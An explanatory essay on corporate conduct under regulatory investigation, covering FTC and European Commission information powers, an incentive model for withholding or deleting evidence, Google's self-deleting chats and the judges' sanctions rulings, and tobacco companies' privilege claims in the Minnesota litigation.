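# How Firms Behave Under Regulatory Investigation, and What It Suggests About AI Companies

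## What investigators can demand and what a firm decides

In a regulatory investigation, a public authority gathers evidence about a company, usually to decide whether the company has broken the law. Competition authorities investigate price-fixing, abuse of market power and mergers. Consumer agencies investigate false claims and harmful products. In the United States, state attorneys general do some of both. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own records, such as emails, chat messages, test results and board slides. At the outset the authority cannot see these records and often does not know which of them exist, so it asks the company for them, and the company's employees and lawyers do the searching.

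A company under investigation therefore has considerable influence over the case against it. Some have used it to hide evidence. Many answer honestly and at great expense, and much conduct falls in between, as when lawyers read a question narrowly or take as long as the rules allow. Investigators began questioning frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) only in the 2020s. Most of what is known about how firms respond comes from older inquiries in antitrust (the US name for competition law), tobacco, pharmaceuticals and social media.

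### The investigators' tools

A compulsory request is a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can send several kinds (FTC, 2025). A subpoena makes a witness testify or a company hand over existing documents. A civil investigative demand can do the same and can also make the recipient write answers to questions, which helps when no existing document contains the fact an investigator wants. Under the statute (U.S. Code, 2011), the agency needs only "reason to believe" that someone may hold relevant material, so the recipient need not be a suspect.

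The agency can't enforce either instrument on its own. A company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and if it still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. The company faces penalties for contempt only if it defies the judge. State subpoenas often work the same way, but in April 2026 the US Supreme Court let some recipients challenge them earlier. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded personal information about the donors of a religious nonprofit. The Court held that the subpoena had already harmed the group's freedom of association enough for it to sue in federal court, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory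 Subpoena Challenges* points out. A company that only wants to keep embarrassing emails private has no obvious claim of that kind.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to write a special report about its organisation, conduct and practices. The agency can use these orders to study a whole industry without a particular violation in mind, and it may publish parts of what it learns. A company that ignores an order receives a notice of default. If it still has not complied after thirty days, it owes a penalty for each further day.

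In merger review, delay hurts the companies more than the government. The parties to a large deal must notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, and typically wait thirty days before closing. If the reviewing agency wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, and the parties cannot close until they have substantially complied and another thirty days have passed. They can also abandon the deal at any point. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 41 second requests, 2.1% of the 1,944 transactions that could have drawn one. Complying can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* reports that reviews ending in a published outcome averaged just under ten months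 in the first half of 2026, down from more than twelve a year earlier. In July 2026 the Justice Department returned to targeted second requests, in which the parties first hand over the material most likely to settle the question and must produce the rest only if the department still needs it.

Once somebody files a lawsuit, court discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. A judge settles disputes and can punish evasion. Private plaintiffs can use discovery too, so a company may keep a document from a regulator and still have to give it to a customer's lawyer years later.

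The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can request information from a company in two ways. Its competition department can send a simple request, which must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the penalties for wrong information (Better Regulation, *Article 18 Requests for information*). The company may decline to answer, but if it does answer, the Commission can fine it for anything incorrect or misleading. The commissioners can instead adopt a formal decision as a body, which binds the company. The Commission can then also fine the company for an incomplete answer, a late one or none, according to Bird & Bird's *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests*. Regulation 1/2003, the governing law, caps these fines at 1% of annual turnover and allows a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company supplies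 what a decision demands (EUR-Lex, 2009).

The same regulation lets the Commission carry out unannounced inspections, known as dawn raids. Officials may enter offices and vehicles, copy business records in any medium, seal rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. They may also enter the homes of directors and employees if they reasonably suspect that relevant records are kept there and a national judge agrees. Inspections give the company less control over the search than any of the Commission's other tools. Interviews are weaker, because outside an inspection the Commission may question only people who consent. Officials have consulted on compulsory interviews and remote inspections, and respondents mostly asked for safeguards, according to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids*. The Commission planned to propose a revised law in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's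 *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), with agreement among member states no earlier than 2027. In the United States, surprise searches belong mainly to criminal cases and require a warrant.

### One document, from first draft to investigator

Suppose an analyst at an online marketplace runs an experiment and finds that ranking the company's own products first makes shoppers pay more. A competition authority would want to see that finding.

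The analyst first decides whether to write the finding down. She might send a memo, mention the result in a meeting, or drop the subject because a manager has told her to be careful with email. No investigation has begun, and outside fields such as drug trials, the law rarely requires anyone to record such a finding.

If she writes the memo, the company then keeps or deletes it. Most large companies delete old messages on a schedule, which is lawful in itself. But once a company expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it must preserve relevant records, and its lawyers normally issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting them. If the memo disappears after that point, an American judge may allow or instruct the jury to assume that it would have hurt the company, which is called an adverse inference. EU law is less explicit, and the duty to preserve evidence there rests on case law. Hogan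 Lovells reports that respondents were divided when the Commission asked whether the regulation should spell out a power to order preservation.

When a firm receives a request, it begins document production, which means finding the documents the request covers, reviewing them and delivering them. Nobody reads every file in a large company, so the two sides negotiate dates, search terms and a list of custodians, the employees whose files the company will search. If the list includes a vice-president but not the analyst who wrote a relevant memo, and she never sent it upward, the search will miss the memo even though nobody hid it. The choice of custodians matters enough that the Justice Department's 2026 model agreement for targeted second requests has the department itself identify a narrower priority group, according to King & Spalding.

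If the search does find the memo, a lawyer checks it for privilege, the right to withhold material prepared for litigation and confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. A memo that the analyst wrote for her product team is not privileged. If she addressed it to a company lawyer and asked whether the ranking was legal, some of it may be privileged, and the company has to decide how much to claim. The company can then hand the memo over in the first week, in the last delivery before the deadline among a million other pages, or after months of argument about scope.

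Last, someone at the agency reads the memo. FTC staff are generally sceptical of what a company under investigation tells them, according to a guide for practitioners in Antitrust magazine (2017). They believe business executives more readily than outside lawyers, and they give more weight to ordinary-course documents, which employees wrote to do their jobs, than to anything people say in a meeting. The memo is therefore valuable to investigators because the analyst did not write it for them. Training staff to write as though investigators will read their documents removes some of that value, even if the firm keeps every document.

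If, for illustration, the memo had a four-in-five chance of getting through each of the first five stages, and the chances were independent, it would reach the investigator about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A thin file can therefore result from a series of choices, none of which looks like concealment.

### When withholding pays

Economists who study crime treat a decision to break a rule as a bet, and the same approach fits a company's decision about the memo. Let L be the liability that the document adds if the investigator gets it. Let q be the chance that the company is caught withholding it, and S the extra penalty for having done so. A company that hands the memo over pays L. A company that withholds it pays nothing if the concealment holds and L + S if it fails, or q(L + S) on average. Withholding therefore pays when

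L > q(L + S).

Honesty therefore costs the firm less only when S exceeds L(1 − q)/q. If L = $500 million and q = 0.2, the penalty must exceed $500 million × 0.8 / 0.2 = $2 billion. The required penalty rises steeply as detection becomes less likely, from $500 million at q = 0.5 to $4.5 billion at q = 0.1.

Under the EU's 1% cap, only a company with at least $200 billion in annual turnover could be fined $2 billion. The cap for the underlying competition offence is 10% of turnover. If one document made the difference between no fine and the maximum, and hiding it risked at most an extra 1%, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, before disclosure became the cheaper choice. Few documents matter that much, and a company caught hiding evidence may also receive a larger main fine, but the gap between the two caps is still wide. The Commission also has less time to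 punish a bad answer than the offence itself, three years rather than five, although investigative steps restart both clocks up to a limit of double the period.

The value of q depends heavily on whether the investigator has a second source. When Eurofield, a French company in the artificial turf business, answered a simple request in 2023, the Commission compared the reply with papers from its dawn raids and suspected that the reply was incomplete, according to Freshfields. It then sent a binding request. In the merger case involving the packaging group Tetra Laval, officials learned of a relevant technology only several months after their first decision, through the work of a monitoring trustee, according to the Commission decision that LawPlayer reproduces. Without the trustee, they might never have learned of it.

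When a choice is lawful, S is zero and the inequality becomes L > qL, which holds whenever detection is less than certain. A company that cares only about money will therefore prefer never writing the memo, or deleting it on schedule before any duty to preserve it arises, to hiding it once a request has come in.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter to real companies. People, unlike companies, can go to prison, and in the United States destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring a sentence of up to twenty years. No payment by the employer makes up for that. EU procedural fines, by contrast, fall on companies and are expressly not criminal. Lawyers who sign false answers risk their licences, so the person best placed to hide the memo often has the most to lose personally. A company that misleads an agency also loses credibility on everything else it tells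 that agency, which the guide in Antitrust magazine describes as a serious handicap for the rest of an investigation.

Colleagues who know about the memo might also report it. If twenty people have read it and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In the worked example, that alone would halve the penalty needed, from $2 billion to about $1 billion. A less welcome result is that the firm could reduce the chance of a report by letting fewer people read the memo.

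The formula also assumes that someone at the company made a deliberate choice, but often nobody did. An overworked reviewer may miss a file, or a department may never hear about the legal hold. EU law reflects this by allowing fines for negligent as well as intentional failures.

### What evidence from caught firms can support

The 20% in the example is an assumption. There is no good way to measure q, because that would require counting concealments that nobody discovered. Firms that complied are nearly as hard to identify, because a complete and punctual document production doesn't make the news and much of the work of an agency like the FTC is non-public.

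The historical record can't show whether most companies cheat or few do, however many scandals it contains, because the number of scandals depends on both how many companies hide something and how often investigators catch them. Suppose a thousand companies each receive a request. Ten scandals would follow if 5% of the companies hid something and investigators caught a fifth of them, but also if half hid something and investigators caught one in fifty.

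Claims about which methods work best are also unreliable, because the court files contain only the methods that came to light, and those were probably clumsier than the ones that didn't. Trends are unreliable too, since a rise in cases may reflect better detection, more whistleblowers or more litigation. Comparisons between industries have the same problem when one has faced decades of lawsuits and another has faced hardly any.

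Other conclusions hold up well. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a method exists and that a particular rule failed to stop it, which is most of what someone drafting a new request needs to know. Internal documents can show why people in one company acted as they did, even if they reveal nothing about other companies. Arguments from incentives, such as the one about the early stages, depend on the penalties, not on the sample of cases. The evidence is also better where hidden material surfaced for reasons unrelated to how damaging it was, as with Tetra's trustee, or where litigation opened a company's whole archive and exposed its routine habits along with the scandal.

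Hindsight also biases readers. Someone who knows that a company lost its case will see a plan to destroy evidence in its deletion schedule, even if an honest competitor used the same schedule. Many cases settle before any court has tested the accusation against the company's explanation.

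## Records that are never written or are deleted

The analyst's memo in the earlier example could fail to reach an investigator because she never wrote it or because the company deleted it. Google's internal chat system nearly combined the two by letting employees write as freely as they talked and then deleting the text within a day. Three federal judges have examined the practice in separate antitrust cases, so the public can now read Google's policies, its training material, and messages from employees who wanted to leave no record.

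### How Google's chats disappeared

In September 2008 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, sent employees a memo asking them to "think twice before you write about hot topics". He also announced that instant messages would be "off the record" by default. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (2025), by Ben Edelman, a researcher and critic of the company, collects extracts from the memo and from both sides' court filings.

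In later versions of the software, each one-to-one chat had a "history" setting. With history on, Google kept the messages for between 30 days and 18 months. With history off, which was the default, the system erased them after 24 hours. In some named group rooms, history was always on.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store, Google Play. Consumers, other developers and state attorneys general brought similar claims. Google issued a legal hold the next month, covering about 380 employees, about 40 of them custodians. Google automatically kept their email and any chats with history on, but chats with history off still disappeared. Each employee under the hold had to recognise a relevant conversation while it was happening and switch history on, which saved only later messages.

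Google's information governance lead, Genaro Lopez, testified in January 2023 that the company could have switched chat history on for all of these employees at once. It didn't, and nobody checked whether employees were switching it on themselves. The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) reports that two executives testified they had kept history off throughout their time at the company.

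Google's training encouraged employees to keep some discussions off the record. In one exercise, an imaginary product team's device had crashed again, and a colleague had drafted an email to the team lead headed "This Thing Will Never Work". The recommended answer was to leave the email unsent and chat off the record instead, although the trainers warned that anyone in the chat could still copy the text. The email was about a faulty product rather than competition law, so a safety regulator would want to see it.

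Some Google employees learned to avoid creating evidence in their chats. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces exchanges in which people ask each other to "pls turn off history". One of them refused a colleague who wanted to keep some notes because "when history is on, it's discoverable", meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. In January 2020, according to the plaintiffs' filings, an employee proposed a history-off chat that would leave out one colleague because he was under a legal hold. Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences* recounts that another employee, reminded of the hold, replied "Ok maybe I take you off this convo".

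Lawyers suing Google selected these messages, which survive mostly because history was still on when someone asked to turn it off. They prove that some senior people used the setting to avoid disclosure, but they can't show how much of the deleted material mattered.

Google's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2022) argues that most of the missing chat was unimportant, quoting executives who used chat to arrange meetings and ask for quick updates. It also argues that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection, and that Google took them by sending a prompt hold notice, three updates and four reminders. Google complained that the state attorneys general had refused to say how they preserved their own messages. The company had produced 3.1 million documents, including 3,084 relevant chats from a collection of more than 176,000. But the collected chats had history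 on, so they reveal little about what employees discussed with history off.

### How the plaintiffs found out

In April 2021 the Play Store plaintiffs noticed that Google's document production contained surprisingly few chats. In October 2021 Google told them that it had not suspended its deletion of chats after 24 hours. The plaintiffs raised the problem with the judge that December and asked for sanctions in October 2022, and the deletion continued throughout.

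The Justice Department, which was suing Google over its search business, had sent the company a questionnaire in October 2019 that asked for its written retention policies and asked what it was doing to preserve evidence. Google replied that it had put a legal hold in place and that the hold "suspends auto-deletion". It attached two policies, neither of which mentioned the 24-hour rule. The department says that Google first acknowledged the rule to it in January 2023, after the Epic plaintiffs had made the matter public. Google stopped the deletion in the second week of February 2023, as the department was preparing its own motion.

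That is one party's account, and Google objected that the Justice Department had complained too late. The department answered in *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) that Google had not disclosed its policy until that January and had produced nearly 20,000 chats late.

Plaintiffs in a third case, about advertising technology, compared Google's chats before and after the deletion stopped. For two trial witnesses, the volume of substantive chats rose eightfold. The plaintiffs chose those two, so the figure may not reflect the average employee, but it does cast doubt on the claim that chat was for logistics.

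### What Rule 37(e) punishes

Spoliation is the American legal term for the loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records. A judge first asks whether the party should have preserved the material because it expected litigation, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether other evidence can replace what is missing. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the opponent present evidence about the deletion.

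The harshest sanctions, an adverse inference by a judge or jury and a ruling that ends the case in the opponent's favour, require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. Before 2015 some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone. The rule's drafters wanted to stop that, partly because companies were spending heavily to keep everything in case a court later decided they had kept too little.

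A judge can still respond when records are lost through carelessness. In *Dish Network LLC v. Jadoo TV Inc* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a defendant had lost emails through negligence or gross negligence. The judge refused to order the jury to assume the emails would have hurt the defendant, but allowed a milder instruction that let the jury evaluate their destruction for itself.

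### Three judges and the same practice

James Donato, the judge in the California Play Store case, was not sceptical of Google's position at first. At a hearing in May 2022 he compared chats to "the tail on the dog" beside emails and memos. After hearing live witnesses in January 2023, he found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs of proving this and postponed deciding on any harsher penalty until trial. The plaintiffs requested more than $3 million, according to JD Supra's *Lessons Learned from Google Litigation*.

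At the trial in late 2023, Judge Donato told the jurors that they "may infer" that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, as quoted in The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the* (2023). The jurors, who were free not to draw that inference, found unanimously for Epic. Donato refused to overturn the verdict, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) that trial testimony about the company's habits had been even more troubling. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025 and refused a rehearing that September, in a ruling reprinted in Google's *Stay Appendix* (2025) for the Supreme Court. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether the inference affected the result.

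Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case in Washington, ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. He declined to punish it over the chats because a sanction would not have changed that conclusion, but he sharply criticized its conduct. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* quotes him as writing that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Legal Dive also reports his warning that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril".

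Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising technology case in Virginia, called Walker's memo an "incredible smoking gun" at a hearing in August 2024. She warned that the deletions would damage Google's credibility about its intent. Google argued that the government's request for an adverse inference came too late and that the government had not proved the loss of any relevant message. In April 2025 Brinkema found Google liable on most of the case using the evidence that survived. She imposed no sanctions for the deletions, though Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes her as writing that the company's conduct "may well be sanctionable".

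The difference comes more from procedure than from any disagreement about Google. Donato had to tell a jury how to treat the missing chats before it reached a verdict. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves, so they could find Google liable first and then ask whether the chats still mattered. The government had wanted a jury in the advertising case, but Google paid the roughly $2.3 million in claimed damages in advance, and Brinkema ruled that this left nothing for a jury to decide.

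Mehta and Brinkema could set aside the issue of the deleted chats because the government had enough other evidence. Neither had to say what would happen if a company's deletions left its opponent with too little evidence to win. Each rejected part of the government's case, and no one can tell whether the missing chats would have changed those rulings. In May 2025, advertisers in New York also asked for an adverse inference over the same conduct, according to MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025).

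### Why an adverse inference may not deter

A company that withholds a document risks somebody finding it. If it deletes the document, the other side can at best prove that something is missing. The calculation in the previous section therefore needs changing. Let L again be the liability that a message would add. Let d be the chance that the opponent proves the loss, and i the chance that the judge then finds intent. Suppose the jury treats the missing message as m times as damaging as it really was. Keeping the message costs the company L. Deleting it costs d × i × m × L on average, so deletion is cheaper whenever

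d × i × m < 1.

If the opponent has an 80% chance of proving the loss (d = 0.8) and a 50% chance of proving intent (i = 0.5), the company is better off keeping the message only if the jury would imagine something more than two and a half times as bad as the truth. Even if the opponent always proved both, an inference that only replaced the missing evidence (m = 1) would leave the company no worse off than one that kept the message. Legal fees of $3 million hardly change this, because they are small compared with the stakes of a case like Epic's.

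Like the earlier calculation, this one leaves out criminal liability for obstruction and Brinkema's point about lost credibility. A company with harmless messages gains nothing by deleting them and might still make a jury suspicious. The risk of an adverse inference therefore gives companies with nothing to hide a stronger reason to keep their records than it gives companies with something to hide.

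The intent requirement also makes it easier to get away with automatic deletion, because nobody has to decide to delete anything. A judge can recognise intent when an executive wipes a phone after receiving a subpoena. If a default setting erases the messages and the company has told employees to override it, the company can blame them for forgetting. Google made roughly this argument and Donato rejected it, but he had a memo and a training course as evidence. Intent would be harder to prove against a company that set the same default without explaining why. The standard of proof also matters, and the parties disagreed about it. The Justice Department argued in the search case that it only had to show that intent was more likely than not, while Google argued in the advertising case for clear and convincing evidence.

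### Tobacco, Amazon and a fragrance company

British American Tobacco had what it called a document retention policy. In 2001 Rolah McCabe, an Australian woman with lung cancer, sued its Australian subsidiary. In 2002 the trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents, many of them in 1998 soon after an earlier smoker's lawsuit ended, to keep them from future plaintiffs. He struck out its defence, and a jury awarded McCabe about A$700,000.

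The company argued that it was entitled to clear out its files when no lawsuit was under way. The Victorian Court of Appeal largely agreed and overturned the judgment in December 2002, after McCabe had died. It held that a court could punish the destruction of documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Her family kept litigating for years before settling. In 2006 the state of Victoria made it a crime to destroy documents that are reasonably likely to be needed in a legal proceeding.

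In a US lawsuit, government lawyers sought a 1990 memo about the policy by a British lawyer, Andrew Foyle. They argued that it would reveal efforts to destroy or suppress internal research on smoking and health. PR Watch's *Foyled Again, by Big Tobacco* reported that British American Tobacco claimed privilege and that a court ordered it at least three times to release the memo. The article predicted that the company's challenges would outlast the trial. In 2006, the judge in the lawsuit found that tobacco companies had destroyed documents to keep them out of litigation.

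The accusation against Amazon is less settled. In April 2024, during its antitrust case against the company, the FTC told a federal court that senior Amazon executives, including its founder Jeff Bezos, had used Signal's disappearing-message feature after they knew about the agency's investigation. The agency wanted to see what Amazon had told its staff about preserving messages. Amazon called the claims baseless. It said that it had disclosed its limited use of Signal to the FTC years earlier, collected the conversations from employees' phones and let the agency inspect them. The judge set the antitrust trial for February 2027. Accusations of this kind are also a litigation tactic, and companies use them too. According to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*, in August 2026 a federal judge rejected a request by Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, to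 bar a whistleblower's testimony because state attorneys general had allegedly destroyed or failed to preserve evidence. The judge described the request as a "Hail Mary".

The European Commission had an easier case against International Flavors & Fragrances, an American maker of scents and flavourings. During an unannounced inspection in March 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, and the inspectors noticed. The company admitted the deletion and helped to recover the data. In June 2024 the Commission fined it €15.9 million, half of what it would otherwise have imposed. The fine was about 0.15% of annual turnover, well under the 1% cap. Because its officials were in the building, the Commission did not have to guess what the deleted messages contained or wait for a judge to consider sanctions.

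In the United States, an individual's deletion of messages can also make intent easy to prove. In September 2026, Judge Susan Illston found that Karen Evans, the former acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had intentionally destroyed Signal messages (Burris, 2026, *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*). Evans had shortened the auto-delete timer on one chat after the plaintiffs named her as a defendant. Illston held that the plaintiffs were entitled to a presumption that the lost information was unfavourable to the government.

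### When deletion is legitimate

Companies usually delete records for reasons other than concealment. Keeping messages costs money, mainly because lawyers must later search and review them, and hackers could steal any message that is stored. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Preservation can also harm people outside a dispute, as critics argued when a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

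One argument for not keeping chats is that people think better when they can be tentative, and that a chat resembles a phone call, which nobody expects a company to record. Google gave this reason in its retention memo. The argument has some force, but candid messages are also valuable as evidence. A company that teaches its staff to leave things unwritten may also mislead its own managers. In August 2026, states suing Meta said that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before it reached the head of Instagram, to reduce his exposure to litigation. He testified that this was "all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*.

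Whether deleting records is legal in the United States depends mainly on timing. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose staff had shredded papers about its client Enron as an investigation approached. The Court said that, in ordinary circumstances, a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid retention policy. That protection ends when the duty to preserve records begins, and a company's own claims sometimes establish that date. The Justice Department argued that Google must have expected litigation by May 2019, because that was when it began withholding documents on the ground that it had prepared them for litigation.

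In January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department revised their standard preservation letters, second requests and other demands to name collaboration tools and ephemeral (self-deleting) messaging. Companies already had a duty to keep such messages, but the new wording makes it harder for them to claim that they misunderstood, and so makes intent easier to prove if the messages disappear. In November 2024 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to ask how a company manages ephemeral messaging when assessing its antitrust compliance programme. Neither change requires a company to keep its chats before it expects an investigation.

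## Legal privilege as a way to withhold research

A company that has kept a written finding may still refuse to hand it over by claiming privilege. An opponent can sometimes obtain material prepared for litigation, which American lawyers call work product, by showing a substantial need for the facts and no reasonable way to get them elsewhere. Privilege does not make a fact secret. If an engineer knows that a brake fails in cold weather and emails a lawyer about it, the email may be privileged, but she must still answer if questioned about the brake under oath.

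The company first decides which documents qualify. It lists them in a privilege log, which gives each document's author, recipients, date, subject and ground for withholding. The other side has to judge the claims from those entries. A judge can read disputed documents in private but seldom has time to read many.

Companies can still stretch the rules in several ways. Employees can copy a lawyer on an ordinary business message. Managers can put scientists under the lawyers' direction, so that a safety study looks like preparation for a lawsuit. A company can also claim privilege over thousands of documents at once and describe them so vaguely that outsiders cannot tell which claims are wrong.

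When a judge rejects a privilege claim, the company usually just has to hand over the document, so the extra penalty for withholding it (S in the earlier formula) is close to zero. A doubtful claim is therefore worth trying, since even a failed one delays disclosure by months. Many wrong claims are innocent, though. Reviewers may damage the client's case if they release a privileged document by mistake, but they rarely face consequences for withholding an ordinary email, so a nervous reviewer withholds it.

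### Lawyers and tobacco research

In January 1954 the big American cigarette makers except Liggett published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to put a respected scientist in charge. They founded a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1970 the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, was still advertising that the research was independent and the findings were "not secret".

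Most of the council's money went to scientists chosen with the help of an outside advisory board. But the industry's lawyers picked some projects themselves, for their usefulness in court, in Congress and in public relations. These "special projects" skipped the advisory board, although the council's scientific director had to find merit in them. A project he disliked could become a "lawyers' special project", funded outside the council. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) say that the industry meant to publish the council's special projects, while the lawyers' special projects included research that might incriminate smoking and that the industry then called privileged. The three represented Minnesota in its lawsuit against the industry, so this is the winning side's account, though it quotes the companies' own files at length.

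Mark Gehan, a special master (someone a court appoints to examine evidence on its behalf), heard both sides in that lawsuit in 1997. His *Report of Special Master* cites a 1978 letter in which Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the council's advisory board, complained about the lawyers and proposed renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The report also describes a 1979 plan by Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, to bring scientific information under legal privilege. Under the plan, the company's British affiliate would send over its documents without separating those that concerned litigation from the rest.

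The companies had substantial evidence in their defence. By 1996 the council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 scientists, who had published about 6,100 papers. Some of those papers linked smoking to disease, and reports by or for the Surgeon General cited more than 250 of them. Several special-project researchers swore that nobody had interfered with their work. Sommers himself had testified in 1988 that he would have resigned if the companies had taken part in approving grants. Gehan found no evidence that the council had stopped a grant recipient from publishing, and his findings of fraud did not cover the ordinary grant programme.

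The companies' own scientists had less freedom. In the 1950s Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, began writing reports on the health hazards of smoking, with titles such as "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". They contained no legal advice, but they stayed in lawyers' files for more than forty years. The privilege log described a typical one as a report to help lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue". The company also withheld more than 2,500 scientific reports by Frank Colby, saying he wrote them as a consultant to its legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby under oath whether he had done the analysis for the whole company, he answered only that it "was channeled through the lawyers".

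### How Minnesota opened the files

An earlier attempt to obtain the special projects documents had failed. In *Haines v. Liggett*, a smoker's case in New Jersey, a magistrate judge upheld the companies' privilege claims. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, then read a selection of the documents and ordered their release in 1992. In an extract that PBS reproduces, he concluded that the industry had "intentionally employed" privilege to guard against unwanted disclosure. The companies appealed, and the appeals court reversed the ruling, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al*. The reversal was on procedural grounds, and the court gave the case to another judge. The plaintiff's lawyers, who had spent millions of dollars, gave up before a court ruled on the privilege claims again.

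Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the tobacco industry in August 1994. The companies produced tens of millions of pages but claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. R.J. Reynolds described the subject of more than 6,800 of them in only a few words, such as "scientific research". The plaintiffs' lawyers still worked out from the log entries that R.J. Reynolds had withheld more than 19,000 documents about research on smoking and health, roughly 40% of all its privilege claims.

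On 9 May 1997 the trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ruled that the companies could not advertise favorable research while claiming privilege for research that might be unfavorable. He reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty to study the dangers of its product and warn its customers, and that sending the results to a lawyer doesn't cancel that duty. He also found enough evidence to open an inquiry under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reports that he cautioned he had not concluded that any crime or fraud took place. The companies denied hiding studies with their lawyers.

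The exception applies only to advice that helps with present or future wrongdoing. A client who confesses an old fraud to a lawyer and asks for a defence keeps the privilege. The party seeking the documents has to show some evidence of the wrongdoing and a close connection between it and the advice. The companies argued that Minnesota also had to prove every element of fraud, including that someone had relied on their statements. Gehan disagreed, partly because the state's consumer protection laws did not require such proof. But he asked whether fraud was more likely than not, a stricter test than most courts apply at this stage.

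Fitzpatrick calculated that Gehan would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of work, to spend five minutes on each of the 150,000 documents then in dispute. The companies insisted on a ruling for each document and suggested that Gehan start with about twenty. An estimate of the share of invalid privilege claims from a random sample that small would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. Fitzpatrick told the two sides to sort the documents by subject. The companies refused to propose any categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list of twelve.

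Gehan chose documents at random within the categories and told the companies in advance which ones he would read. They promptly withdrew many of their claims over those documents. Minnesota's lawyers accused them of trying to skew the sample, and Gehan kept the documents in it. A company that knows only a sample will be read can claim privilege freely and withdraw its bad claims when those documents are chosen. But if a bad sample can make it lose privilege over the whole category, each weak claim puts the sound claims in that category at risk, and S is no longer zero.

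The first test came when Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, settled with Minnesota in 1997 and gave up its privilege. The other companies objected to the release of Liggett papers that they said belonged to a joint defence. Gehan recommended releasing 834 of these papers, and Fitzpatrick agreed, finding that the industry's lawyers had abused the privilege process. Ciresi and colleagues say in one place that this was about 30% of the disputed documents, but their own count of roughly 2,000 would make it about 42%.

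In February 1998, a few weeks into the trial, Gehan recommended the release of four of the fourteen categories in the main collection:

- documents that other courts had already found unprotected, together with about 400 that Minnesota's lawyers had picked out;
- scientific research on smoking and health;
- documents about the special projects;
- documents about the companies' public statements on health.

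He upheld privilege in most of the others, including those about children, advertising, additives and lawyers' communications in tobacco lawsuits, the Associated Press reported that month. Some of the material he released had never been privileged. He released the rest under the crime-fraud exception, finding that lawyers had manipulated the industry's science, or tried to, and had created privilege claims to conceal dangerous information.

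Bob Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, told the Associated Press that nobody should lose privilege over documents the reviewer had not read. His objection was reasonable because a category called "scientific research" can contain a real request for legal advice, which Gehan's method would also release. Minnesota's Supreme Court called reading every document "an impossibility" but declined to rule whether the procedure was proper. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to stop the release, and the plaintiffs received about 39,000 documents. The case settled a month later.

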